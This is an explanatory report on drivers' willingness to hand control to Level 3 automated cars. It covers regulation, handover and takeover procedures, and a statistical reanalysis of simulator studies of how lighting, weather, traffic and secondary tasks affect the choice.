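# Why Drivers Hand Control to Level 3 Cars, and How Much the Choice Differs Between People

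## What does a driver decide when handing control to a Level 3 car?

A Level 3 car can do all the driving on certain roads and in certain conditions, and while it does, the person in the driving seat may stop watching the road. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it signals that person to take over, and they must respond. Engineers call this conditional automation.

Drivers of Level 3 cars can choose to keep driving themselves, even in a traffic jam, so the system can affect safety, traffic or comfort only where a driver has decided to let the car drive. Giving control to the car is called a handover, and taking it back is called a takeover. Researchers call a driver's readiness to make a handover in a given situation the willingness to give control.

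### Who drives, and who watches the road

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, divides driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how the person and the system share the work. At Level 0 the person does everything, though the car may still brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or manages the speed, as adaptive cruise control does. A Level 2 system does both, but the person must keep watching the road and correct the system when it goes wrong. A Level 3 system also monitors the road, and the person only has to take over when it fails or runs out of suitable road. A Level 4 system handles those situations itself, so everyone aboard is a passenger. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on where it works.

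A level describes the feature in use, not the car. One vehicle can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, and it operates at Level 0 whenever the driver switches all of them off. The manufacturer assigns each feature's level based on how it designed the feature to work, not on test results.

While a Level 3 car drives itself, the driver doesn't have to drive or supervise it but must stay able to respond. SAE International calls this being "receptive" and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without having watched it. The driver must respond when the car signals them to take over, and must also notice an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre, even if no warning sounds. They aren't expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. They can't sleep, because the system still depends on them to respond.

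SAE International advises against the word "control" in this context because saying that a driver "does not have control" sounds as if the driver has lost all authority over the car. Researchers who study handovers use the word anyway. By giving control, they mean letting the system drive, which the driver can stop at any time.

In 2022 the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed the term "user-in-charge" for the person in this position. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) explains the term as someone who could operate the controls but is not a driver while the car drives itself. Who should be blamed when something goes wrong is still debated. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The FIA, the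 international motoring federation, then argued in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

### Where the system works

Makers design each Level 3 system to drive only on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and light. These are its operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain". A system might work only on motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and between clear lane markings. It has to check these limits itself, and the driver cannot switch it on outside them.

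The conditions in which a Level 3 system can drive may not have sharp limits. SAE International describes a system that needs visible lane lines and comes to a short stretch of worn paint. It can steer for a while using its map and the car in front, but if the paint stays missing, it prompts the driver to take over. A driver who hands over control in light rain therefore cannot know exactly how long the system will keep driving.

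Level 3 cars also have to work in mixed traffic, alongside human drivers who cut in and brake late. This is harder than running an airport shuttle on an enclosed track, even though such shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades. A driver who hands over control is therefore partly judging how well the system will cope with everyone else on the road.

### One motorway trip

Suppose a woman commutes by motorway in a car whose Level 3 system works at up to 60 km/h. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers her car's automated lane keeping system, the first type of Level 3 system to get international rules. The original version of the regulation set the 60 km/h limit. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves when they need to bring the car to a safe stop.

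A driver joins the motorway at 100 km/h, controlling the car herself. The Level 3 system is off, as it is after every engine start, and she can't switch it on at this speed. Some minutes later, the traffic slows to a crawl and a display shows that the system is ready.

In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues simulated this handover on Dutch roads with eight professional driving assessors. Each assessor sat at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car while a hidden human driver acted as the automation. When the car slowed below 60 km/h in a traffic jam, a screen turned purple, and the assessor could hand over control by pressing two buttons on the wheel with both thumbs, which turned the screen blue. Assessors who did not press the buttons stayed in manual mode.

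When our commuter presses the button, the regulation allows the system to start only if she is in her seat with the belt fastened, the car passes its self-check, its data recorder is working, and the road bars pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. She can then read her messages, but the car keeps monitoring her. It warns her unless at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, head movements or a touch on the controls, have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car issues a request to take over. It does the same if she unbuckles her belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.

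When the jam clears, the car signals her to take over and stops any film or game on its built-in screens. The system keeps driving, and must make the signal more insistent within four seconds. If she still does nothing, the car may begin to slow to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first signal. Once it has stopped that way, the system stays unavailable until she restarts the engine. In this case she takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road, and the system switches off. It is not allowed to fall back to a lesser form of steering assistance, so from then on she is doing all of the driving.

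Ten seconds is not much time to take back control. In a Department for Transport study, 97 people read, played Tetris or did a puzzle during simulated motorway trips that ended with roadworks or a clearing jam. Some took longer than ten seconds to resume driving, although nobody had told them about the limit and the instruction was to take over when they felt ready. One drawback of handing over control is therefore that the driver commits to taking it back later, at short notice and at a moment they do not choose.

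### Who may start each change

| Change | Who starts it | If the other side does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | The driver only | Not applicable: the car must already be ready |
| Takeover by choice | The driver | The system switches off; an emergency manoeuvre may delay this |
| Takeover on request | The car | The car slows to a stop |

A Level 3 car can require the driver to take back control, but only the driver can decide to hand it over. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the system becomes active only through a deliberate action by the driver, and SAE International also leaves the decision to engage it to the driver. This matters because Level 3 depends on a person who has accepted the duty to respond to takeover requests, and a driver whose car had switched itself into automation might not know about that duty.

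A Level 3 system will not turn on outside its operating conditions, so a record of someone driving by hand is ambiguous. The driver may have declined to hand over control, never had the chance, or not noticed the display showing that the system was available.

An experimenter can also remove the driver's choice. In the Department for Transport's study, every trial began with the car already driving itself. This design suits research on takeovers, but it doesn't show how willing drivers are to hand over control. Much of the Level 3 literature likewise studies takeovers rather than willingness. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies on how fast people take over, whereas Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023), in *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, knew of no earlier systematic analysis of willingness to give control.

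### Buying, intending and taking back

Drivers decide whether to hand over control each time the traffic slows, whereas they buy a car once and weigh its price, make and other features. An owner who paid for the system may rarely use it, and someone who would never have paid for it may use it happily in a hire car. Ansar and colleagues similarly argue that neither a willingness to pay for a Level 3 car nor a plan to use one guarantees that the driver will hand over control when the time comes. Such intentions concern automation in general, while each handover depends on the circumstances at that moment, such as the traffic, the rain or a message waiting on the phone.

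Drivers often take back control for reasons other than preference. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) separates mandatory takeovers, which the car requests because of, for example, a broken-down vehicle ahead, from discretionary ones, which drivers start for their own comfort or because they want to be more involved. A mandatory takeover can be used to learn about the road, but it reveals almost nothing about the driver's wishes. Even a discretionary takeover does not always show distrust. The Dutch assessors had to take over before a motorway exit to follow their route, because the simulated system would only follow the main carriageway.

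### Four ways to measure willingness

The cheapest method is to ask people in a survey whether they would use a Level 3 car. Most respondents have never sat in one, so they are judging something they haven't experienced. Ansar and colleagues list the usual problems as hypothetical bias, little realism, and preferences that shift once people gain knowledge or experience. Some researchers show participants pictures or a written description of the technology before the questions. This helps participants understand the technology, but their answers still have no consequences for them.

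During a simulated drive, participants can rate how willing they would be to let the car drive at that point, while seeing the dark road or slow traffic. A rating can show hesitation that a button press cannot. But one person's seven out of ten may be another's five, and there is no fixed score at which a person presses the button. Asking for a rating also interrupts the drive and prompts participants to think about handing over control.

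Recording whether drivers actually switch avoids having to infer their behavior from what they say they would do. In the Toronto virtual-reality experiment by Ansar and colleagues, drivers gave control to the car in 129 of 172 drives, or 75%. But a yes-or-no measure counts a driver who switches after ten seconds the same as one who switches near the end. People who have come to a laboratory to try an automated car may also press the button out of curiosity, since they face no risk of a real crash. Pressing it does not mean that the driver has stopped supervising. The Dutch assessors knew that they could look away, yet they generally kept watching the traffic. That result may not hold for ordinary commuters, because it comes from eight experts on short drives who had to talk aloud about what they saw, which probably kept their eyes on the road.

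The share of the trip spent in automation is the most complete behavioural measure, but also the one most distorted by how long the system is available. If a 30-minute commute contains ten minutes of suitable traffic, a driver who uses the system for every available second scores only 33%. In a simulator, where the system can be available throughout, the score depends mostly on when the driver switches it on. In a five-minute drive, switching after one minute and staying in automation gives 80%, and switching after four minutes gives 20%. Ansar and colleagues also counted only drives with one handover, which excluded those with repeated switching. The excluded drives were less than a fifth of the total, but they may well be the ones in which people were least sure what they wanted.

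### Odds and the logit coefficient

Studies that record switching usually report their results as logit coefficients, which rest on odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p), and in the other direction p = odds / (1 + odds).

A handover rate of 75% gives odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 to 1. Analysts work with odds because they can grow without limit while the probability stays below 100%. If darkness instead added 30 percentage points to every driver's handover rate, a driver who already hands over 75% of the time would reach 105%.

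A logit model takes the natural logarithm of the odds and adds up the effects of the factors:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x records whether a factor is present or how large it is. Each b is a logit coefficient, the change in the log odds when x rises by one unit, which multiplies the odds by e to the power b. A coefficient of zero leaves the odds unchanged, and a negative one lowers them.

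In the simplest model that Ansar and colleagues fitted, having a non-driving task, such as reading or a phone game, on a night drive has a coefficient of 2.31. Since e to the power 2.31 is about 10, the factor multiplies the odds of a handover by ten. Odds of 3 become odds of about 30, and 30 / 31 is roughly 97%. How much the probability moves depends on where it starts, as this reference's own calculation shows:

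| Handover rate without the factor | Odds | Odds with a coefficient of 2.31 | Handover rate with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 75% | 3 | 30 | 97% |
| 95% | 19 | 191 | 99.5% |

The row for 75% is an illustration, not a forecast for the Toronto drivers, because their overall rate of 75% already includes the night drives with a task. The coefficient is also uncertain. Its 95% interval, calculated here from the t-statistic of 3.60 in the same model, runs from a threefold to a 35-fold increase in the odds, which would raise a rate of 75% to between 90% and 99%.

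An ordinary logit model gives every driver the same coefficient for a given factor. A mixed logit model lets the factor's effect vary from person to person, and a latent class model lets it vary between hidden groups of people.

Multiplying the odds of an event by some number does not make the event that many times more likely, though researchers often interpret it that way. Ansar and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.92 for drivers who had made a handover before and whose highest qualification was from a college, and they conclude that such drivers are about 6.92 times more likely to give control. The coefficient actually multiplies the odds by about 6.8. For a driver who starts with a 75% probability of handing over control, that raises the odds from 3 to about 20 and the probability to 95%, which makes a handover about 1.3 times as likely.

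## What did drivers do when an experiment let them choose?

In the Toronto experiment, Ansar and colleagues let 68 people in a virtual Level 3 car choose whether the car drove. The participants made 172 drives of about five minutes each. They handed over control in 129 and drove by hand throughout the other 43. The researchers varied the light, the weather, the traffic and whether the driver had something else to do, so we can compare how often people handed over under each combination.

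### The simulator and the sixteen scenarios

The experiment ran on software called the Virtual Immersive Reality Environment, or VIRE. *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behavior Experiments* introduced it to add realism to stated preference experiments, in which people choose between options that a researcher describes. VIRE's developers first used it to study what pedestrians in Montréal wanted from streets with automated cars.

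Djavadian, Farooq and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual Immersive Reality based Analysis of Behavioral Responses*, added a steering wheel and pedals to a virtual reality simulator and ran a pilot with 17 graduate students and employees of their laboratory. Participants made pairs of trips through a virtual downtown Toronto, driving on one and riding in a fully automated Level 5 car on the other, and then chose the trip they preferred. They preferred being driven in 19 of 43 comparisons. In 14 of those 19, the passenger could read a virtual newspaper or play a maze game on a virtual phone.

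The pilot's participants also chose the automated car more often in light traffic (13 times) than in heavy traffic (6 times). This surprised the researchers, who traced it to the simulator. Other cars appeared at random around people who were driving themselves, so their road was sometimes emptier than the automated car's. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how traffic affects the choice.

In the later experiment, people drove a Level 3 car and could switch to automation on the move, which was closer to a real handover than comparing two finished trips. Ansar and Farooq used the same platform and scenarios to study takeovers, and their sessions typically took about 30 minutes. Participants filled in a questionnaire, practised in the simulator and then drove four scenarios picked at random. Fewer than 2% felt dizzy in the headset, and the researchers stopped those sessions and discarded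 the data. Cars averaged about 85 km/h in the four seconds after drivers chose to take back control, so they were not in slow traffic.

The 16 scenarios covered every combination of four conditions: day or night, clear sky or rain, heavy or light traffic, and a non-driving task or none. The task was again the newspaper or the maze game, this time on a mounted display. Ansar and colleagues collected the drives in two waves. In the first, 47 people had a mixture of handover and takeover scenarios and contributed about 90 handover drives. In the second, 21 new people had only handover scenarios and contributed another 82, so fewer than a third of the participants made almost half of the handover drives. The researchers wanted at least ten drives per scenario and got between 8 and 14.

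### How often people handed over

The table below rearranges the counts that Ansar and colleagues publish for each scenario. Each cell gives the number of drives with a handover out of all drives in that scenario. The totals, the percentages and all later figures that combine scenarios were calculated for this report.

| Weather and traffic | Day, no task | Night, no task | Day, task | Night, task |
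|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, heavy traffic | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 10 of 14 | 11 of 11 |
| Clear, light traffic | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Rain, heavy traffic | 6 of 10 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Rain, light traffic | 5 of 10 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 13 |
| All | 28 of 41 (68%) | 28 of 43 (65%) | 33 of 45 (73%) | 40 of 43 (93%) |

Drivers handed control to the car in at least half of the drives in every scenario. They did so in all 19 drives on clear nights when they had another task to do. The lowest rate was 5 of 10 drives, on rainy days in light traffic when they had nothing else to do.

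The two scenarios with the most refusals both had rain and light traffic but no task. Ansar and colleagues attributed the refusals to the combination of rain and light traffic. But in those conditions, drivers handed over in 21 of 23 drives when they had a task, compared with 12 of 22 when they didn't. The weather and traffic were the same, so they can't explain the difference.

Each condition's effect is easier to see after averaging over the other three. The rates in the last column come from Ansar and colleagues' summary of the drives by condition.

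| Comparison | Rates from the scenario counts | Rates in the published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Task against no task | 83% and 67% | 82% and 68% |
| Night against day | 79% and 71% | 78% and 73% |
| Clear against rain | 79% and 72% | 79% and 73% |
| Light against heavy traffic | 77% and 73% | 77% and 74% |

With roughly 86 drives on each side of a comparison, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of six to seven percentage points. The 16-point difference for the task is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. The differences for light, weather and traffic are all about 1.2 standard errors or less, and chance often produces differences that small. Light, weather and traffic may still have an effect, because an experiment of this size would probably miss one of five or even ten points.

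The two columns differ because the published figures do not fully agree. The summary has 93 drives with a task, but the scenario counts add up to 88. For heavy traffic, the summary has 88 drives and the scenario counts have 90. The summary's percentages also imply 130 handovers, not 129. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern, but some conclusions below depend on two or three drives.

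### Night made a difference only when there was a task

Drivers with a task handed over control more often at night (93% of drives) than during the day (73%). Drivers without a task did so slightly less often at night (65%) than during the day (68%).

When drivers had a task, the handover rate was higher at night than by day in all four combinations of weather and traffic, although the gap was tiny in rain with light traffic. Without a task, the rate was higher at night in rain and lower at night in clear weather, at both traffic levels.

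In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one condition depends on another. Without a task, the odds of a handover were 28 to 13 (about 2.2) by day and 28 to 15 (about 1.9) at night, so night multiplied the odds by about 0.87. With a task, the odds were 33 to 12 (2.75) by day and 40 to 3 (about 13.3) at night, so night multiplied them by about 4.8. The size of the interaction is the ratio of the two multipliers, about 5.6, which has a natural logarithm of 1.72.

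The standard error of that figure is 0.83, the square root of the sum of one divided by each of the eight counts. Almost half of that sum comes from one small count, the three drives in which people kept control at night with a task. The interaction is about 2.1 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. If people had kept control in four of those 43 drives instead of three, it would be 1.8 standard errors from zero. It is also 1.8 when the interaction is measured in percentage points instead of log odds.

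Even 2.1 may be too high, because the calculation treats the 172 drives as if each had a different driver. Only 68 people made them, and when someone always or never hands over control, each repeat drive adds less information than a drive by someone new.

Ansar and colleagues suggest that drivers hand over control when driving demands more attention, for example at night, or when they want to do something else. The scenario counts fit the second reason better. If drivers wanted relief from a demanding road, night should have raised the handover rate even among people with nothing else to do, and it didn't. Rain and heavy traffic are also demanding, but the rates in both were slightly lower.

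It is also unclear whether the simulated night was particularly demanding. In Ansar and Farooq's takeover study, participants rated their mental workload after each scenario using the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. In a model of the ratings from 304 takeovers, night drives in light traffic had the lowest workload. The normalised score was 0.14 higher for night drives in heavy traffic and 0.08 higher for day drives. These ratings come from drives that ended in takeovers and cannot show why anyone handed over control, but they make it harder to assume that driving at night was demanding in itself.

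A better test would measure workload during the same drives in which people choose whether to use the automation. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), drivers in a simulator could switch the automation on or off at any time once it announced that it was available, and they rated their current trust and mental workload. The timing of workload may matter as well as the amount. *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation* (Wagner, 2023) found that decisions to engage automation depend on when and how the driver's load changes. Averages over five-minute drives cannot show this effect.

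A task may matter more at night because people feel able to glance at a newspaper or a phone on a bright road but not on a dark one, so handing over becomes the only comfortable way to do the task. This is a guess, and Ansar and colleagues did not test it. With an interaction this uncertain, the task may also raise handovers by a similar amount at all hours.

### What the coefficient of 2.31 measures

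The coefficient for a night drive with a task is the largest in Ansar and colleagues' simplest model, at 2.31, and it is 2.43 in their mixed logit model. It applies to the combination, so it doesn't measure the effect of night or of a task alone.

The coefficient's variable equals one for a night drive with a task and zero for any other drive. The coefficient therefore compares 43 drives with the other 129 combined, which include day drives with and without a task and night drives without one. People handed over control in 93% of the 43 drives and 69% of the 129. In a model with only this variable, the coefficient would be 1.79.

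A more informative model would have separate terms for night, for the task and for the two together. From the scenario counts, those terms are:

| Term | Coefficient | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Night, without a task | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Task, by day | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Extra effect of night and task together | 1.72 | 5.6 |

They add up to 1.82. Almost all of the effect comes from the combination, as Ansar and colleagues assumed in choosing their variable, but the sum is smaller than 2.31. The difference presumably comes from the other variables in their model, which include the driver's age, licence, education and locus of control (how far people believe they control events). Adjusting for these can be legitimate, since the people who happened to get the night scenarios may have differed from the rest, but it also makes the published coefficient depend on which personal traits the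 researchers included.

Multiplying the odds by six or by ten leads to nearly the same probability here. A driver who would hand over control 69% of the time without the task and the darkness would do so about 93% of the time with them if the coefficient is 1.79 (a multiplier of six), and about 96% if it is 2.31 (a multiplier of ten).

### Rain, darkness and heavy traffic together

The same model has a negative coefficient, −1.04, for drives at night, in rain and in heavy traffic. Ansar and colleagues conclude that drivers are not comfortable with automation in those conditions. That finding would be important if it held, because drivers might most want help on a dark, wet, crowded motorway but also trust the car least there.

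Only 22 drives took place in such conditions, and people handed over in 17 of them. That is 77%, slightly more than the 75% for the experiment as a whole. The comparison with other night drives depends on whether there was a task:

| Night drives | In rain and heavy traffic | In other weather or traffic |
|---|---|---|
| With a task | 9 of 11 (82%) | 31 of 32 (97%) |
| Without a task | 8 of 11 (73%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

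Drivers with a task handed over control less often in bad conditions, while drivers without one did so more often. Both differences depend on a few people. The negative sign is largely due to two drivers who had a task and still kept control. Two refusals out of 11 would be unremarkable in most scenarios, but only one driver in 32 refused in the comparison group, so the drop is big on the log-odds scale.

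Even so, the counts do not produce anything close to −1.04. A model fitted to them with just two variables, night with a task and night with rain and heavy traffic, gives the second a coefficient of about −0.3 with a standard error of about 0.6, which is compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction. Most of the published figure must therefore come from the adjustments for who the drivers were, or from differences between the data behind the model and the published counts. Ansar and colleagues' estimate also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a t-statistic of −1.77, or −1.65 in the mixed logit model.

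The published coefficients can also be checked against what drivers did. For a driver with a middling score of 6 on the 13-point locus-of-control scale and none of the other traits in the model, the constant of 2.33 and the coefficient of −0.20 per point give log odds of 2.33 − 1.20 = 1.13, or a 76% chance of a handover. At night, in rain and heavy traffic, with no task, the log odds fall to 0.09 and the chance to 52%. The actual rate in that scenario was 73%. Eleven drives are too few to rule out 52%, and those drivers may have differed from the hypothetical one. Still, the model predicts a fall in that scenario that does not appear in the counts.

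### How long the car did the driving

Ansar and colleagues also modelled the share of each trip that people spent in automation, using only the drives with a single handover. Their fit statistics imply that there were 106 of these, by this reference's own calculation. (One of the statistics, the Bayesian information criterion, depends on the number of observations, so one can solve for it.)

They first analysed the share with an ordinary linear regression. They then sorted the drives into low (up to 39% of the trip), medium (40% to 66%) and high (67% to 95%) use of automation. They set the boundaries with a method called Jenks natural breaks, which makes the drives within each group as alike as possible. To these groups they fitted an ordinal logit model, which is a logit model for several ordered outcomes instead of two.

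| Predictor | Linear regression (t-statistic) | Ordinal logit (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration while driving by hand | 0.48 (6.73) | 1.80 (2.98) |
| Night | 0.28 (2.05) | 0.89 (1.93) |
| Non-driving task | 0.24 (1.74) | 0.48 (1.10) |

Both models also include familiarity with automated cars and several personal traits. Neither includes weather or traffic.

The linear regression's coefficient of 0.28 for night means 0.28 standard deviations, not 28 percentage points. The paper calls the share of a trip in automation "normalized", and the published fit statistics work out only if that share has a standard deviation of one. The regression's constant is also −0.66, and a raw share cannot be negative. The boundaries between the three groups, which hold roughly equal numbers of drives, suggest a standard deviation of around 25 points. On that rough basis, night added about seven points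 to the share, or some 20 seconds of a five-minute drive, and a task added about six points.

In the ordinal model, each drive has a score that adds up the effects of its predictors. A drive with a score of zero has about a 65% chance of falling in the low group, 29% in the medium group and 5% in the high group. If the same drive takes place at night, its score rises by 0.89 and the chances become 44%, 44% and 12%, a noticeable shift towards longer use, though the estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

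So night seems to matter on its own here, whereas in the yes-or-no choice it mattered only with a task. The two results are compatible because the time models, unlike the analysis of the choice, leave out everyone who kept control throughout. Among people who handed over at least once, those driving at night tended to spend slightly more of the trip in automation. The time models also have separate terms for night and task but none for the combination. The longer use at night could therefore come mainly from drivers with a task, as the effect of night on the choice did, but this can't be determined from the published coefficients.

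Acceleration has by far the strongest effect, and it is the hardest to interpret. People who accelerated more while driving by hand spent a larger share of the trip in automation. Ansar and colleagues suggest that this could reflect chaotic switching decisions, or night and multitasking. It could also result from when people hand over. Someone who hands over early drives by hand only at the start of the trip, when a car is likely to be picking up speed, so their average acceleration will be high. Someone who hands over late adds minutes of steady driving, which lowers the average. If so, acceleration is partly a result of when the driver handed over and can't help explain that timing. The linear regression accounts for 56% of the variation in the share, but some of that may come from the effect of handover timing on acceleration.

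Ansar and colleagues prefer the ordinal model because it has the lower Akaike information criterion, a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The comparison is invalid because the criterion can rank only models of the same outcome, and here one model predicts an exact share while the other predicts one of three groups.

### How far the results carry over to real driving

The overall rate of 75% is the least trustworthy number in the experiment because nobody could get hurt. The 21 people in the second wave also drove only scenarios about handing over, so they may well have guessed what the researchers were interested in. Comparisons between conditions are usually more reliable, because the artificial setting affects all of them, but this is less true for darkness and rain. A wet road at night is alarming because drivers might crash, and a simulator removes that risk. Weather could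 therefore have a small effect in virtual reality but a large one on a motorway.

The sample was also narrow. Students made 119 of the 172 drives, and people over 40 made only 15. Students handed over control in 77% of their drives and employed people in 72%, so there is no sign that being a student made much difference. But the data include too few older commuters to show much about how they would choose, and they are likely buyers of cars with expensive driving systems.

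The researchers also decided which drivers had a task and what it was. This is a strength, because the drivers with a task were not simply the ones who like to look at their phones. But people may care much less about a maze game than about a message from their boss, which would make the measured effect too small. Drivers who find a newspaper in front of them during an experiment may also assume they ought to read it and hand over control out of politeness, which would make the effect too large. The counts are not enough to tell which bias is stronger.

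The main reason for caution is how Ansar and colleagues built their model. They first looked for correlations, then kept mainly the variables that were statistically significant, including combinations such as night with a task. Four conditions with two settings each allow 76 such variables, counting each condition and every combination of two, three or four settings, even without personal traits. If none of them had any real effect, about four would still pass the usual significance test by chance. The variables kept this way also tend to have exaggerated coefficients, because random variation that makes an effect look larger also makes it more likely to pass the test.

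The effect of the task shows up in the plain comparison of 83% with 67%, so it does not depend on this search, but the special role of night does. To test that role properly, researchers would need to choose that one comparison in advance and collect new drives. Halving the standard error of the interaction would take about four times as many drives, or nearly 700.

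## Do drivers hand over more when driving is harder, darker or wetter?

Ansar and colleagues concluded that drivers give control to the car when driving demands more attention, although handovers in their own experiment were slightly rarer in rain and in heavy traffic. Either result is plausible. Driving through a storm is hard work, so drivers who mainly want relief should hand over more often. But a crash also seems more likely in a storm, so drivers who trust themselves more than the car should hand over less often.

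Researchers call the amount that a traffic situation demands of whoever is driving its situation complexity. It is awkward to study because a complex situation usually raises a driver's workload and sense of risk together, and these may push in opposite directions. The model in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* has room for both. In it, a driver uses the automation whenever at least one of three conditions holds:

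T > θ_T or R < θ_R or W > θ_W

T is the driver's trust in the automation, R is the risk the driver perceives, W is mental workload, and each θ is that driver's own threshold. A construction zone that raises both R and W therefore removes one reason to use the automation and adds another.

Sibibalan Jeevanandam and Neera Jain, who developed the model at Purdue University, tested it on 16 people aged 19 to 31. Each made one drive through a simulated city, where construction zones with moving workers forced traffic to merge left. The simulation paused at some red lights and stop signs so that drivers could rate their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. In the construction zones, trust tended to fall while perceived risk and workload rose. The researchers estimated which thresholds each driver crossed when using or not using the automation. Six drivers crossed only the trust threshold,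 three crossed only the risk threshold, two crossed both, and one crossed the trust and workload thresholds. They found no crossings for the other four.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that drivers hand over control for relief. In the model, high workload can switch the automation on but never off, so a takeover by an overloaded driver can only count as an effect of trust or risk. The drivers also had no other task, and Jeevanandam and Jain suspect that watching the automation was not demanding enough for workload to matter.

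### Ratings from a frozen drive

The clearest evidence that drivers keep control in complex situations comes from *A Path towards Sustainable Vehicle Automation* (Tomasevic, Young and colleagues, 2022), a study from Monash University in Australia. The researchers asked 40 people aged 18 to 79 how willing they were to hand over control at particular moments. Each person made four simulated drives of about seven minutes, covering a city road with a 50 km/h limit and a country highway with a 90 km/h limit, each once by hand and once with the car driving.

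The simulation froze for ten seconds in each of five situations. The simplest was an open road with no other cars. In the others, the driver followed a car only 1.5 seconds ahead, looked for a gap at a junction without traffic lights, drove through rain and fog, or met an oncoming car that signalled to overtake when there was no room but never pulled out. During each freeze in the manual drives, people rated their willingness to hand over control from 1 ("very unwilling") to 4 ("very willing") and how safe the situation felt from 1 to 100.

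| Situation | Mean willingness to hand over | Odds ratio against the open road (95% interval) | Perceived safety against the open road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 3.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Following a car | 2.56 | 0.44 (0.26 to 0.74) | −14 points |
| Giving way at a junction | 2.35 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.62) | −20 points |
| Rain and fog | 2.29 | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.47) | −40 points |
| Oncoming car | 1.99 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.30) | −32 points |

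The odds ratio is the number by which a situation multiplies the odds of a higher willingness rating. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of drivers would be willing to hand over on the open road, which is odds of 4. By this reference's own calculation, the oncoming car would lower the odds to about 0.6, or 37% of drivers. The same calculation gives 50% for rain and fog and 64% for following a car.

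All four harder situations made drivers less willing to hand over control, even though Tomasevic and colleagues had told them that the automation could handle every situation in the drives. None of the intervals comes near 1. Speed did not significantly affect willingness to hand over. In the automated drives, people were more willing to take control back in every harder situation than on the open road, and also more willing at 90 km/h than at 50 km/h.

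One sentence in the paper's results states the opposite, that the odds of preferring automation rose with complexity. This must be a mistake, because every harder situation has an odds ratio below 1 in the table that the sentence describes, and the average ratings and the paper's conclusions agree with the table.

Tomasevic and colleagues' discussion of rain and fog also doesn't match their table. To compare the manual and automated drives, they converted all the ratings into a preference for one mode or the other. They write that people who met rain and fog while the car was driving had a weaker preference for manual control than people who met them while driving themselves, and they take this as a sign that most participants accepted that the system could cope. But the odds ratio for preferring automation in the table is 0.53, which means that the preference for manual control was stronger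 when the car was driving. The average ratings agree with the table. Subtracting the willingness to take back control from five puts both kinds of drive on the same scale, where a higher score favors automation, and the score for rain and fog is then 2.04 in the automated drives and 2.29 in the manual ones. The simulated car kept its speed in the fog, and perhaps people didn't like that.

### How closely willingness follows perceived safety

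Drivers who were "very willing" to hand over rated the situation about 41 points safer than those who were "very unwilling". In the automated drives, those who were "very willing" to take back control rated the situation 43 points less safe than those who were "very unwilling". Tomasevic and colleagues conclude that perceived safety can predict willingness.

The association between perceived danger and keeping control is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. People gave both ratings within the same ten seconds, so someone who had just rated a situation as dangerous may have said they would keep control to be consistent. The situations also didn't rank in exactly the same order on the two ratings. Rain and fog felt the least safe, but drivers were least willing to hand over when facing the oncoming car. This may be because an oncoming car might require a sudden decision, whereas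 fog mostly requires driving slowly.

The question was also about how safe the situation was, not whether the person or the car would handle it better. Participants rated following another car more than ten points safer when the automation was driving than when they were, but people driving by hand were less willing to hand over there than on the open road.

The study's design probably widened the gap between the open road and the other conditions, because the open road came directly after the rain and fog in both the city and highway drives and may have seemed unusually easy. Tomasevic and colleagues also acknowledge that most participants had never used Level 3 driving before, and that people tend to prefer manual control when they first use a system.

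Some of these situations matter less for Level 3 cars on the road. On the physically divided roads where UN Regulation No. 157 allows automated lane keeping, a driver would not meet an oncoming car trying to overtake or have to find a gap at a junction. Following a car, the most common situation in the traffic jams for which these systems were first designed, averaged 2.56, just above the middle of the scale. Reluctance may therefore be much milder on a motorway than in the situation with the oncoming car.

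### Cruise control in harder traffic

In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) of the University of Liège in Belgium recorded what 29 drivers did in a simulated car, whereas ratings show what people say they would do. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for the car in front. This is only Level 1 automation, so switching it on brings much less relief and requires much less trust than handing control to a Level 3 car.

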